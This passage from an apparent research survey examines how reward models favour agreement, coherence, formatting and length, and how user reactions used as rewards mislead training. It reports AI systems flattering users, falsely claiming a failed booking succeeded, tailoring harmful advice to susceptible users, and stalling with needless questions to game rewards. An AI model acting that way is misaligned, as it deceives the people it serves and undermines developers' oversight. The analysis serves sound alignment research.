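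The choice of statistic can reverse a test's result even when the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose that on every prompt the scores of agreeing answers and corrections both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that agreeing answers average 0.2 lower. A randomly chosen agreeing answer would outscore a randomly chosen correction 44% of the time. The average score of 64 agreeing answers would exceed that of 64 corrections on only 13% of prompts, and only because of sampling error. If the researchers instead used this reward model to pick the best of 4,096 agreeing answers, that answer would outscore a random correction almost every time.

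## Tests of how reward models score fluency, coherence and presentation

Coherence and fluency are hard to test in isolation because they run through the whole text, and changing one usually changes something else. By contrast, an experimenter can add a hedge and leave the rest of the answer alone. Researchers have used several indirect methods to test coherence and fluency, such as deleting parts of the reward model's input or correlating its scores with a measure of style. Layout is easier to isolate, because removing bold type from an answer doesn't alter its claims.

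### Coherence in mathematical solutions

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used four reward models to score language models' solutions to mathematics problems with part of the input missing or changed. They deleted the question, half of the steps, or everything except the final answer. They also attached solutions to the wrong question, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. The reward models had learned from labels for correct and incorrect solutions, not from people's preferences, so their scores are supposed to estimate the probability that a solution is right.

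Deleting the question changed the scores least, and deleting all the steps changed them most, even though the final answer stayed the same.

The researchers also used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks when two Llama-based reward models each chose among eight solutions. The outcome model learned from labels for whole solutions, and the process model learned from labels for individual steps. The small language model that wrote the solutions solved 24.8% without selection.

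| What the reward model read | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Full solution, no question | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Wrong question and full solution | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the two reward models kept 71% and 77% of the benefit of selection. This is plausible because a solution that contradicts itself or contains an arithmetic error is usually wrong, and a reader can often spot such flaws without seeing the problem. Solutions also tend to repeat numbers from the problem.

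Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess coherence and need the question much less than people assume. The first claim is better supported than the second. Removing the question harmed the outcome model's performance about as much as removing half of the solution. For two Skywork reward models, removing the question reduced the gain from choosing among 16 solutions by less than half a point, but the full gain was only two or three points.

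The last row of the table also shows that the question affects the scores when it is present. With the wrong question attached, selection was no better than picking at random. A perfect checker would do no better, because none of the eight solutions answers the wrong question and all deserve the same low score.

One result does suggest shallow checking. On school mathematics, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than replacing the whole question did. Either change makes nearly every solution wrong, so if the scores depended on whether the solution answered the question, both changes should have affected them about equally. The larger effect of changing the numbers looks more like the result of matching numbers in the question with numbers in the solution.

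Internal consistency can therefore stand in for correctness, and it works well as long as wrong answers tend to be inconsistent. It fails when a solution misreads the problem and then reasons correctly. Among the four answers about boiling water on a mountain, a consistency check would catch answer C, which contradicts itself, but pass answer B, which reasons correctly from a false premise. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often reward models prefer answers with such mistakes. Their reward models relied heavily on coherence even though they were trained on accurate labels, so I expect models trained on hurried raters' choices to rely on it at least as much.

 

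Reward models may also give some credit for wordiness. *CoLD* (2025), a study of reward models that score mathematical reasoning step by step, links high scores to redundant phrasing and verbose transitions, which add no reasoning.

### Familiar styles

Raters tend to prefer text that a language model finds probable, so a reward model trained on their choices might do the same. Fein and colleagues tested a narrower possibility, which is that reward models favour the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses to 2,400 user prompts and computed how probable each response was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For language model m, the measure is

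s_m(y | x) = log P_m(y | x) / (length of y in bytes)

Dividing by length makes long and short responses comparable. Subtracting the median of the same measure for the other nine models then gives a relative likelihood, which is positive when the response is more typical of model m than of the others. The final step was to calculate the rank correlation between this relative likelihood and the reward.

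The correlations were weak on average, with a mean size between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models, though some individual correlations were larger. All five gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models, while DeBERTa gave it higher scores.

Style accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of rewards when the correlation is 0.1, and about 14% when it is 0.37. If style and reward were both normally distributed, the response closer to the favoured style would score higher in 53% of random pairs at a correlation of 0.1 and 63% at 0.37.

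These figures are weak evidence about fluency in general. All ten models assign high probability to ordinary, well-written English, so subtracting the median removes most of the effect of fluency and leaves what is distinctive about each model's writing. The correlations also combine responses to different prompts, although rewards are comparable only within a prompt. They may partly reflect quality, since text that resembles a newer model's output may be better than text that resembles Llama 2's.

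The evidence is mixed on whether reward models favour the language models they are built on. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 had correlations of 0.11 and 0.19 with that model's style, but the two built on Qwen3 had correlations of only 0.06 and −0.05 with the style of their own base models.

Reward models' inheritance from the language models they are built on is clearer in word choice. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models. Those built on Llama favoured words associated with the psychological dimension of agency (competence and assertiveness), while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with communion (warmth and cooperation). The difference appeared even when the preference data and training were identical, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the probabilities that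 the original language models assigned to the words. A reward model can therefore have preferences about wording that did not come from raters' judgments.

### Shortcuts and exceptions

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what their PRISM reward models memorised and found that authorship had the strongest influence on the models' performance. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different random subsets of the data, so that each preference pair was used to train 20 copies and withheld from the other five. They then compared how well the two groups predicted the user's choice. If the copies not trained on a pair still predict the choice well, it fits a general pattern. If only the copies trained on the pair do well, they have probably memorised an exception.

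The copies consistently scored some language models' responses above others', and generally favoured the models that users liked. Recognising which model wrote a response is therefore often a useful shortcut. It fails when a popular model writes the worse response, and the copies had to memorise those cases. The shortcut doesn't work in the second dataset, Community, because the same language model wrote all the responses to each prompt.

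Copies that were not trained on a pair also predicted the user's choice better when the user had preferred the longer or more complex response. In the PRISM pairs that required the most memorisation, the preferred response was usually short, sometimes a single word.

Compliance with the user's request was another shortcut. The copies readily predicted the user's choice when it was a compliant response, but had to memorise cases in which the user preferred a refusal. On PRISM, responses with disclaimers also required more memorisation. These patterns could disadvantage an answer that rightly says the question can't be answered as asked, though the study did not test such answers separately. Most of the copies started from a language model with only a billion parameters, but a smaller experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

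### Lists, jargon, padding and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closer to a controlled test of presentation. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one of five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to reduce the same feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, so both showed traces of GPT-4o's rewriting. Four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data scored 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged every pair.

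The last column counts how often a reward model's choice differed from the majority of the three people.

| Strengthened feature | Reward models favoured it | People favoured it | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | about 13% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | less often than people | about 50% | 40.6% |

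Structure is the only feature on which the reward models and people largely agreed, mostly because both nearly always chose the structured version. Two judges who each chose it 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, would disagree on only 19% of pairs. For jargon, two independent judges with the rates in the table would disagree on 49% of pairs. The reward models and people disagreed slightly more often than that, so their choices about jargon were apparently unrelated.

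The vagueness result is the most worrying, because a vague answer contains few claims that anyone could check. It is also less reliable than the others, partly because the three people who judged those pairs were the researchers themselves. In the published example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points while the specific answer is in prose, so some of the vague answer's advantage may have come from its layout.

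People preferred the shorter version on the whole, but any one verdict on length could easily have gone the other way. The reported agreement rates imply that all three people chose the same version in 57% of the vagueness pairs with a clear majority, but in only 16% of the length pairs.

To find out where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, labelers preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time, whereas people in the controlled comparison chose the jargon only about 20% of the time. This is probably because jargon accompanies expertise in ordinary answers, and the labelers were rewarding the expertise.

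A reward model learns only the correlation between a feature of a response, such as its length, and whether the response was preferred. *RRM* (2024) describes an extreme case in which a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens if 80% of preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64, and 54.4% to a gap of 0.18. On the hard question where correctness adds only 0.41, a structure bonus of 0.64 would put a well-organised wrong answer ahead of a plain correct one. But the 0.64 probably overstates the effect of layout alone, since carefully organised answers may also be better in other ways.

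### Bold type and lists

To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses that contained a particular pattern and removed the pattern, which gave them 200 pairs per pattern (*From Lists to Emojis*). The table shows how often five of the models they tested chose the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. A score of 50% means no preference for either version.

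| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |

Four of these five models strongly favoured bold type, but they favoured emoji between 15% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. The models therefore shared no general preference for decoration, and the same emoji could raise a response's score from one reward model and lower it from another.

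These win rates don't show how much better an answer's content must be to outweigh a formatting pattern. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 switched its preference from answer B to answer A once A had extra formatting. In one of them, both answers correctly worked out the length of a building's shadow, and B was slightly more rigorous. Formatting there decided between two answers of similar quality, which is much less worrying than making GPT-4 prefer a wrong answer.

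In the same study, a small amount of data was enough to create such a bias. The researchers removed every pair containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version always won. A reward model trained without the added pairs chose the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before filtering, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs.

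After the filtering, the added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about formatting, and the formatted response won in all of them, so the result is less surprising than the percentage makes it seem. In an ordinary dataset, where formatted responses sometimes lose, 500 such pairs would probably matter less. The practical danger is with rare patterns, where a few hundred one-sided labels may be the only evidence.

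### Polish that helps the reader

Some formatting deserves a higher score. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and bold type can help someone find the dose in an answer about a medicine. But in one example from Zhang and colleagues' study, the task is to name the category of a news headline. Both answers consist of the words "Arts & Culture", and the preferred one puts them in bold, although this doesn't make the answer more useful.

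Asking people to compare versions with the same content is a reasonable first test. By that standard, structure usually helps, but padding and jargon don't. Raters can like how an answer looks without understanding it any better, so it would be more informative to measure whether readers find the dose faster or notice more errors. Good layout could even do harm, because the numbered points in answer B about boiling water make a false argument easier to follow.

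Presentation, like hedging, might lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. Fein and colleagues tested this for length.

### Long correct answers and short wrong ones

For each school mathematics problem, the test used a correct solution and an incorrect one from the same language model, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The model then rewrote the correct solution to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

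| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models, showed the familiar bias toward longer solutions. It could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that was also the longer one. The four newer models favored shorter solutions. For example, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a shorter wrong solution at least as high as the verbose correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct solution was concise.

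Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection by developers, who had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long responses. The fairly small language model that wrote the extra text may also have contributed by adding mistakes.

When response length varied naturally, it had almost no correlation with the newer models' rewards. Among 64 solutions to the same mathematics problem, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.03, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa. The newer models therefore seem to penalise heavy padding but not ordinary differences in length.

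For everyday requests, the measured correlation between length and reward depends on whether researchers pool the prompts. Fein and colleagues measured it for the five reward models on responses to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. The correlations averaged 0.32 in absolute value with all prompts pooled, but only 0.10 within individual prompts. Pooling inflates the figure if some requests both call for longer answers and receive higher scores. Only the correlation within a prompt affects which response to that prompt scores highest.

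*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 and concludes that length is not the main factor in its reward model's choices. The reward model chose the longest of five responses 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. This advantage is moderate, and some of it may be justified, because a longer response can contain more of what the user asked for.

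## Users' approval, complaints and silence as a reward signal

Most of the reward models in those tests learned from comparisons that a developer had arranged. Once a chatbot is in use, its users provide another kind of evidence, at almost no cost to the developer, when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, copy an answer, correct it, rephrase their question, or do nothing. These reactions usually concern a single answer rather than a comparison, so the developer has to decide what they mean before a reward model can learn from them.

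### From a reaction to a label

Every reaction has at least one explanation besides the obvious one.

| Reaction | Label a developer might give | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or heart | good answer | the user is saying thanks at the end of a chat |
| Thumbs-down | bad answer | the assistant rightly refused a request |
| Copying | good answer | the user wants to check the answer elsewhere |
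| Correction | bad answer | the user has thought of a new requirement |
| Repeated request | bad answer | the first request was unclear |
| No reaction | good, bad or none | approval, an unnoticed error, or no interest in rating |

The most direct method is to train a classifier that reads the conversation and the answer and estimates the probability of, say, a thumbs-up. That probability then serves as the reward.

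Written follow-ups must first be interpreted to work out what the user meant. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to do this for WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Dropping the ambiguous cases left about 186,000 answers, labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The paper's reward model estimates the probability that an answer exceeds each of the first three levels, and the score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 90%, 60% and 10%, the score is 2.6. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, these scores have a fixed scale, so they can be compared across different prompts.

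Complaints can also help build preference pairs. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer that a user complained about as the rejected response. The current policy then writes the preferred response, given the complaint.

Users complain more often than they praise. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, Peng and colleagues found negative feedback in 17%, positive feedback in 1%, and no explicit feedback in the other 82%. *DRIFT*, which counts whole conversations from the same source, reports dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. According to the paper, only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit ratings.

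Counts of user feedback depend heavily on what qualifies as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, which a stricter reader might treat as ordinary conversation. Automatic labelling adds uncertainty, because a language model that labelled every turn of their hand-labelled conversations found only about 36% of the feedback.

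The last answer in every conversation also has no follow-up message. The user may have left because the problem was solved or because the chatbot was useless, and the log looks the same in both cases.

### What a missing reaction can mean

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe the problem with a short formula. Take copying as the reaction. Let Y* be 1 if the user likes the answer, T be 1 if the user is disposed to react, and Y be 1 if the log records a copy. Then

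Y = Y* · T

A copy appears only if both factors are 1. There are four groups of users, and three of them leave no trace:

| User's opinion | Disposed to react | Log |
|---|---|---|
| likes the answer | yes | copy |
| likes the answer | no | nothing |
| dislikes the answer | yes | nothing |
| dislikes the answer | no | nothing |

A missing copy is therefore not a negative label. It isn't a positive label either, and how much it reveals depends on how often satisfied users copy. If a share p of users like an answer and a share t of those users copy it, the probability that a user who did not copy it liked it is

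p · (1 − t) / (1 − p · t)

Suppose that 80% of users like an answer, and that those who dislike it never copy it. If the answer is text for a document, and 90% of satisfied users copy it, the probability that a user is satisfied falls from 80% to 29% when they don't copy it. In casual conversation, where perhaps 5% of satisfied users copy anything, it falls only to 79%.

Differences between kinds of request would do little harm by themselves, because training compares answers to the same prompt. If users copy code more often than jokes, every answer to a coding request benefits. The ranking goes wrong when two answers to the same request differ in how likely they are to prompt a reaction. Suppose 60% of users like a ready-made paragraph and half of those copy it, while 80% like a useful question about what they need and 10% of those copy it. The copying rates are then 30% and 8%, so a reward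 model that treats silence as disapproval would score the paragraph higher, even though fewer users like it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues propose training two estimators, one for whether a user likes an answer and one for how likely the user is to react. They then divide each silent case among the three silent groups in proportion to their estimated probabilities. They tested this on datasets with explicit ratings, most of which they hid to imitate missing reactions. On UltraFeedback, the naive method of treating silence as disapproval explained 15% of the variation in the true labels, and their method explained 52%. On HelpSteer, the figures were 12% and 31%. The advantage was largest when few satisfied users reacted, as is usual in a real product.

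The simulation shows that the naive method can fail badly, but it gives less reason to trust the correction on real logs. A copying rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users liked the answer and 10% of those copied it, or that 10% liked it and 80% of those copied it. The formula fits both equally well. The proof that the correction is unbiased assumes that the estimated group probabilities are right, and a developer without separate ratings can't check them directly.

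### Errors that nobody reports

The same reasoning applies to complaints. To complain about a wrong answer, a user has to notice the error and then bother to say so:

P(complaint | wrong answer) = P(notices the error) × P(complains | has noticed)

Suppose a wrong answer comes in two versions, one hedged and one confident, and that 40% of users notice the error in the hedged version but only 20% notice it in the confident one. If a quarter of those who notice the error in either version complain, 10% of users will complain about the hedged version and 5% about the confident one.

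If a reward model learns to predict the absence of a complaint, it gives the hedged version 90% and the confident version 95%, although both are equally wrong. With log-odds as the reward, the gap is ln(19) − ln(9), or about 0.75, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the confident version by about 1,760. With the probability itself as the reward, the gap is only 0.05 and the multiplier 1.65. Both rewards favor the confident version, but the size of the effect depends greatly on how the probability is converted into a reward, which is a technical choice unrelated to users.

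Halving the share of errors that users detect can also hide a real decline in accuracy. If a cautious model is wrong 30% of the time, then at the rates above, users complain about 3% of its answers. If a confident model is wrong 40% of the time, they complain about 2%. A developer who chose between the two models by complaint rate would release the less accurate one.

These numbers are hypothetical, and the effect is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. The inference rests on the finding that crowd-workers missed more errors in authoritative answers, but crowd-workers differ from users. A user whose program breaks notices the error whatever the answer's tone. People who catch a confident mistake may also be more annoyed by it, and if they were twice as likely to complain, the extra complaints would cancel the effect.

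Evidence is mixed on how well users' reactions track accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, participants who trusted the chatbot more were less often right when its answer was wrong. A warmer tone had no detectable effect, so manner does not always affect how well people catch errors. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with genuine answers than with hallucinated ones in every condition, so approval carries some information about truth.

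Users who don't notice an error sometimes approve of the answer rather than just staying silent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It found cases in which users adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, and then acted on them by filing documents, moving home or ending relationships. Most of these users still expressed belief rather than regret. A system that relied on complaints to detect failures would have counted their conversations as successes.

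In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those that a classifier flagged as likely to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma, McCain and colleagues caution that the classifier makes mistakes, that a flag marks risk rather than proven harm, and that people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But a reward model trained on those ratings might learn to score the risky answers higher.

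### Training on reactions from chat logs

Whether user feedback improves a model depends on how the developer uses it. Liu and colleagues tried several methods on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. One trained Vicuna to give more answers like those users had praised and fewer like those they had criticised. The others had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers for Vicuna to imitate. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench contains short questions written by people, and WildBench contains longer, more complex requests from real users.

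| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, with the complaint shown to the writer | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing the complaint to GPT-4o-mini gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the complex ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest that requests in WildBench already state what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess what users haven't said they want may follow such requests less closely.

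Praise caused a different problem in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people test chatbots. Many of the prompts before positive feedback were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, and users praised it when it complied. Refusals explained few of the complaints in either dataset, because they made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before criticism.

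In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be useful. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. A language model then revised each answer with or without feedback about the error. A large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while a small model fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it.

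They then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the corrected answer 81% of the time for the small model's revisions, but only 55% for the large model's. Liu and colleagues also used language models for scoring, so if such judges miss the benefit of feedback this often, the evaluation may explain some of the disappointing results in earlier work.

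This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The experiment tested whether feedback helps a model revise one answer, whereas Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps a model answer new questions. Many complaints are useful for revising an answer but not for answering new questions. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to check feedback from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as feedback that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

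*DRIFT* reports clearer gains from complaints. Its method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, the win rate rose by 9 percentage points. The length-corrected win rate rose by only 3 points, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. The method also assumes that the new answer is better than the one the user rejected, and nobody checks this.

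The strongest evidence in favour of user feedback comes from Peng and colleagues. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the correct answer when the wrong one has a more attractive style, their larger model was right 69.7% of the time. Eight conventional reward models scored between 42% and 63%. The researchers attribute the difference to users complaining about long, wrong answers. But their models are built on newer language models than most of the others, which may explain part of the advantage. They also did worse than most of the others on RewardBench, a more general test.

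The result also depended on cleaning the data. Users had sometimes complained when the assistant rightly refused a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected the labels in 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. The corrections raised how often their smaller model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%, but also made it more likely to prefer refusals of harmless requests.

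### Feedback from simulated users

Chat logs contain users' reactions to answers a model wrote before it learned from those reactions. If training then rewards users' approval, the model may also learn to influence what users notice and report.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In one scenario, an assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. Admitting the failure tends to earn a thumbs-down. After several rounds of training on this feedback, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the complaint formula, these are answers for which the user's chance of noticing the error is close to zero at the time of the rating.

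In another scenario, only some users approved of harmful advice. Even when they were 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves and gave harmful advice mainly to them. Such behaviour would barely change the average across users.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in these situations, so the experiment can't show how often real users would. It does show that a developer can't rely on sensible feedback from most users to protect the few who reward bad behaviour.

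### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

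This can happen even when the primary reward has no fault. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and the thumbs reward scores it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs reward has 30% of the total weight, the honest answer leads by 0.25 points. At 50%, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. OpenAI has not published the real weights or score gaps.

Before the release, the company's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This one therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback used in training, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in that feedback.

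Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

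OpenAI did not attribute the sycophancy to thumbs ratings alone, although people often cite the episode as proof that such ratings make models sycophantic. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. OpenAI did not report results for a version with only the thumbs reward removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward mattered.

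OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people grow tired of, but less with errors they never discover, because a user can stay satisfied with a false answer for years. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even if the A/B results were good.

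### Later disclosures by developers

Meta has published the most detailed figures on rewards from user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a message from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart (a "Love reaction"). Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, and the researchers labelled all the others 0. If users were pleased with even half of the messages, about half of the zeros went to messages that had pleased them.

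The reward model's average score closely predicted the rate of hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot. Meta then combined this reward with its rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving it either a small or a larger weight, and compared the results in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
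|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot gained them by becoming more cheerful and ending conversations early. Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, and training messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. With the larger weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Unlike the GPT-4o update, this experiment varied the weight of the user signal and kept the rest of training the same, so it is better evidence of what such a reward does.

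Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical of these signals in *CharacterFlywheel*, a later report from Meta on developing chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs ratings, written feedback, and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, but concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

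One reason was that users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so the models learned to score long answers higher than questions. Thumbs-up ratings also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. And the models could predict a rating from the type of conversation, or from how satisfied the user already seemed, without assessing the latest answer. Meta instead used the predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat as extra scores when choosing which sampled answers to train on, which limits how far the policy can exploit them.

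Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, trains its model directly on users' reactions. It reports that one round of this training increased the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. It also found that the model exploited the reward. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, because it was not penalized for edits it didn't make.

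Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions because questions rarely earned a heart from users. Cursor's model learned to ask more because asking a question let it postpone a bad edit. Cursor's two measures, complaints and whether an edit stays in the code, also detect different things. Fewer complaints could mean that the code is better or that its mistakes are harder to spot. An edit that stays in the code has usually survived some use, though it may still contain an undiscovered bug.

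## What happens to models trained against these rewards

To see what a reward does to a language model, researchers usually compare the model before and after RLHF. A difference shows that something in the training changed the model, but the reward may not be the cause, because the later model has usually also seen new prompts and sometimes new example answers. A fault may also predate the reward. The models that Yang and colleagues tested had most of their sycophancy before any preference training.

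A better experiment would train two copies of the same model and change only the reward. Best-of-N selection isolates the reward's effect even better, because the language model stays the same and the user sees whichever of its N answers scores highest.

### Selecting answers for users with false beliefs

When Shapira and colleagues increased N in best-of-N selection, agreement with users' mistakes rose on prompts with a positive reward gap and fell on the others. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated the N answers to each prompt, and the reward model used to measure the gaps selected the one it scored highest.

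Part of this result was nearly guaranteed, since a scorer that favours agreement on average will usually select it. But the prediction could have failed in two ways. The gap came from answers that other models had written under instructions to agree or correct, and the new answers might have been quite different. A few corrections with very high scores could also have made selection favour correction at large N. The prediction held, so a developer can use a measurement that takes fairly little compute to find the prompts on which selection will make a model more agreeable.

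The same study compared the fine-tuned model with a version trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Over the full set of prompts, the PPO version was more sycophantic.

The reward gaps that Shapira and colleagues measured do not readily explain why sycophancy rose in the PPO version, because they favoured correction on 60–70% of prompts. If optimisation raised agreement by 10 points on 35% of prompts and lowered it by 10 points on the other 65%, agreement would fall by 3 points overall. The probable explanation is that other researchers had trained the PPO version with their own reward model, which was not one of the three measured. The comparison is therefore another case of sycophancy rising after RLHF, but only the best-of-N test connects a change in behaviour to a reward with a known bias.

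### Evaluators and wrong answers

Researchers can recognise sycophancy in the text of an answer. Finding out whether training makes wrong answers more convincing is harder, because it requires showing those answers to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a language model read a question about a long story from the QuALITY dataset, chose one of two answers, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then trained it further with PPO.

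The study used three rewards. Two came from reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so a program earned the third reward if it passed the two easiest of the problem's tests. This imitated the study's evaluators, who wrote two or three simple tests in a pilot study. The programming reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

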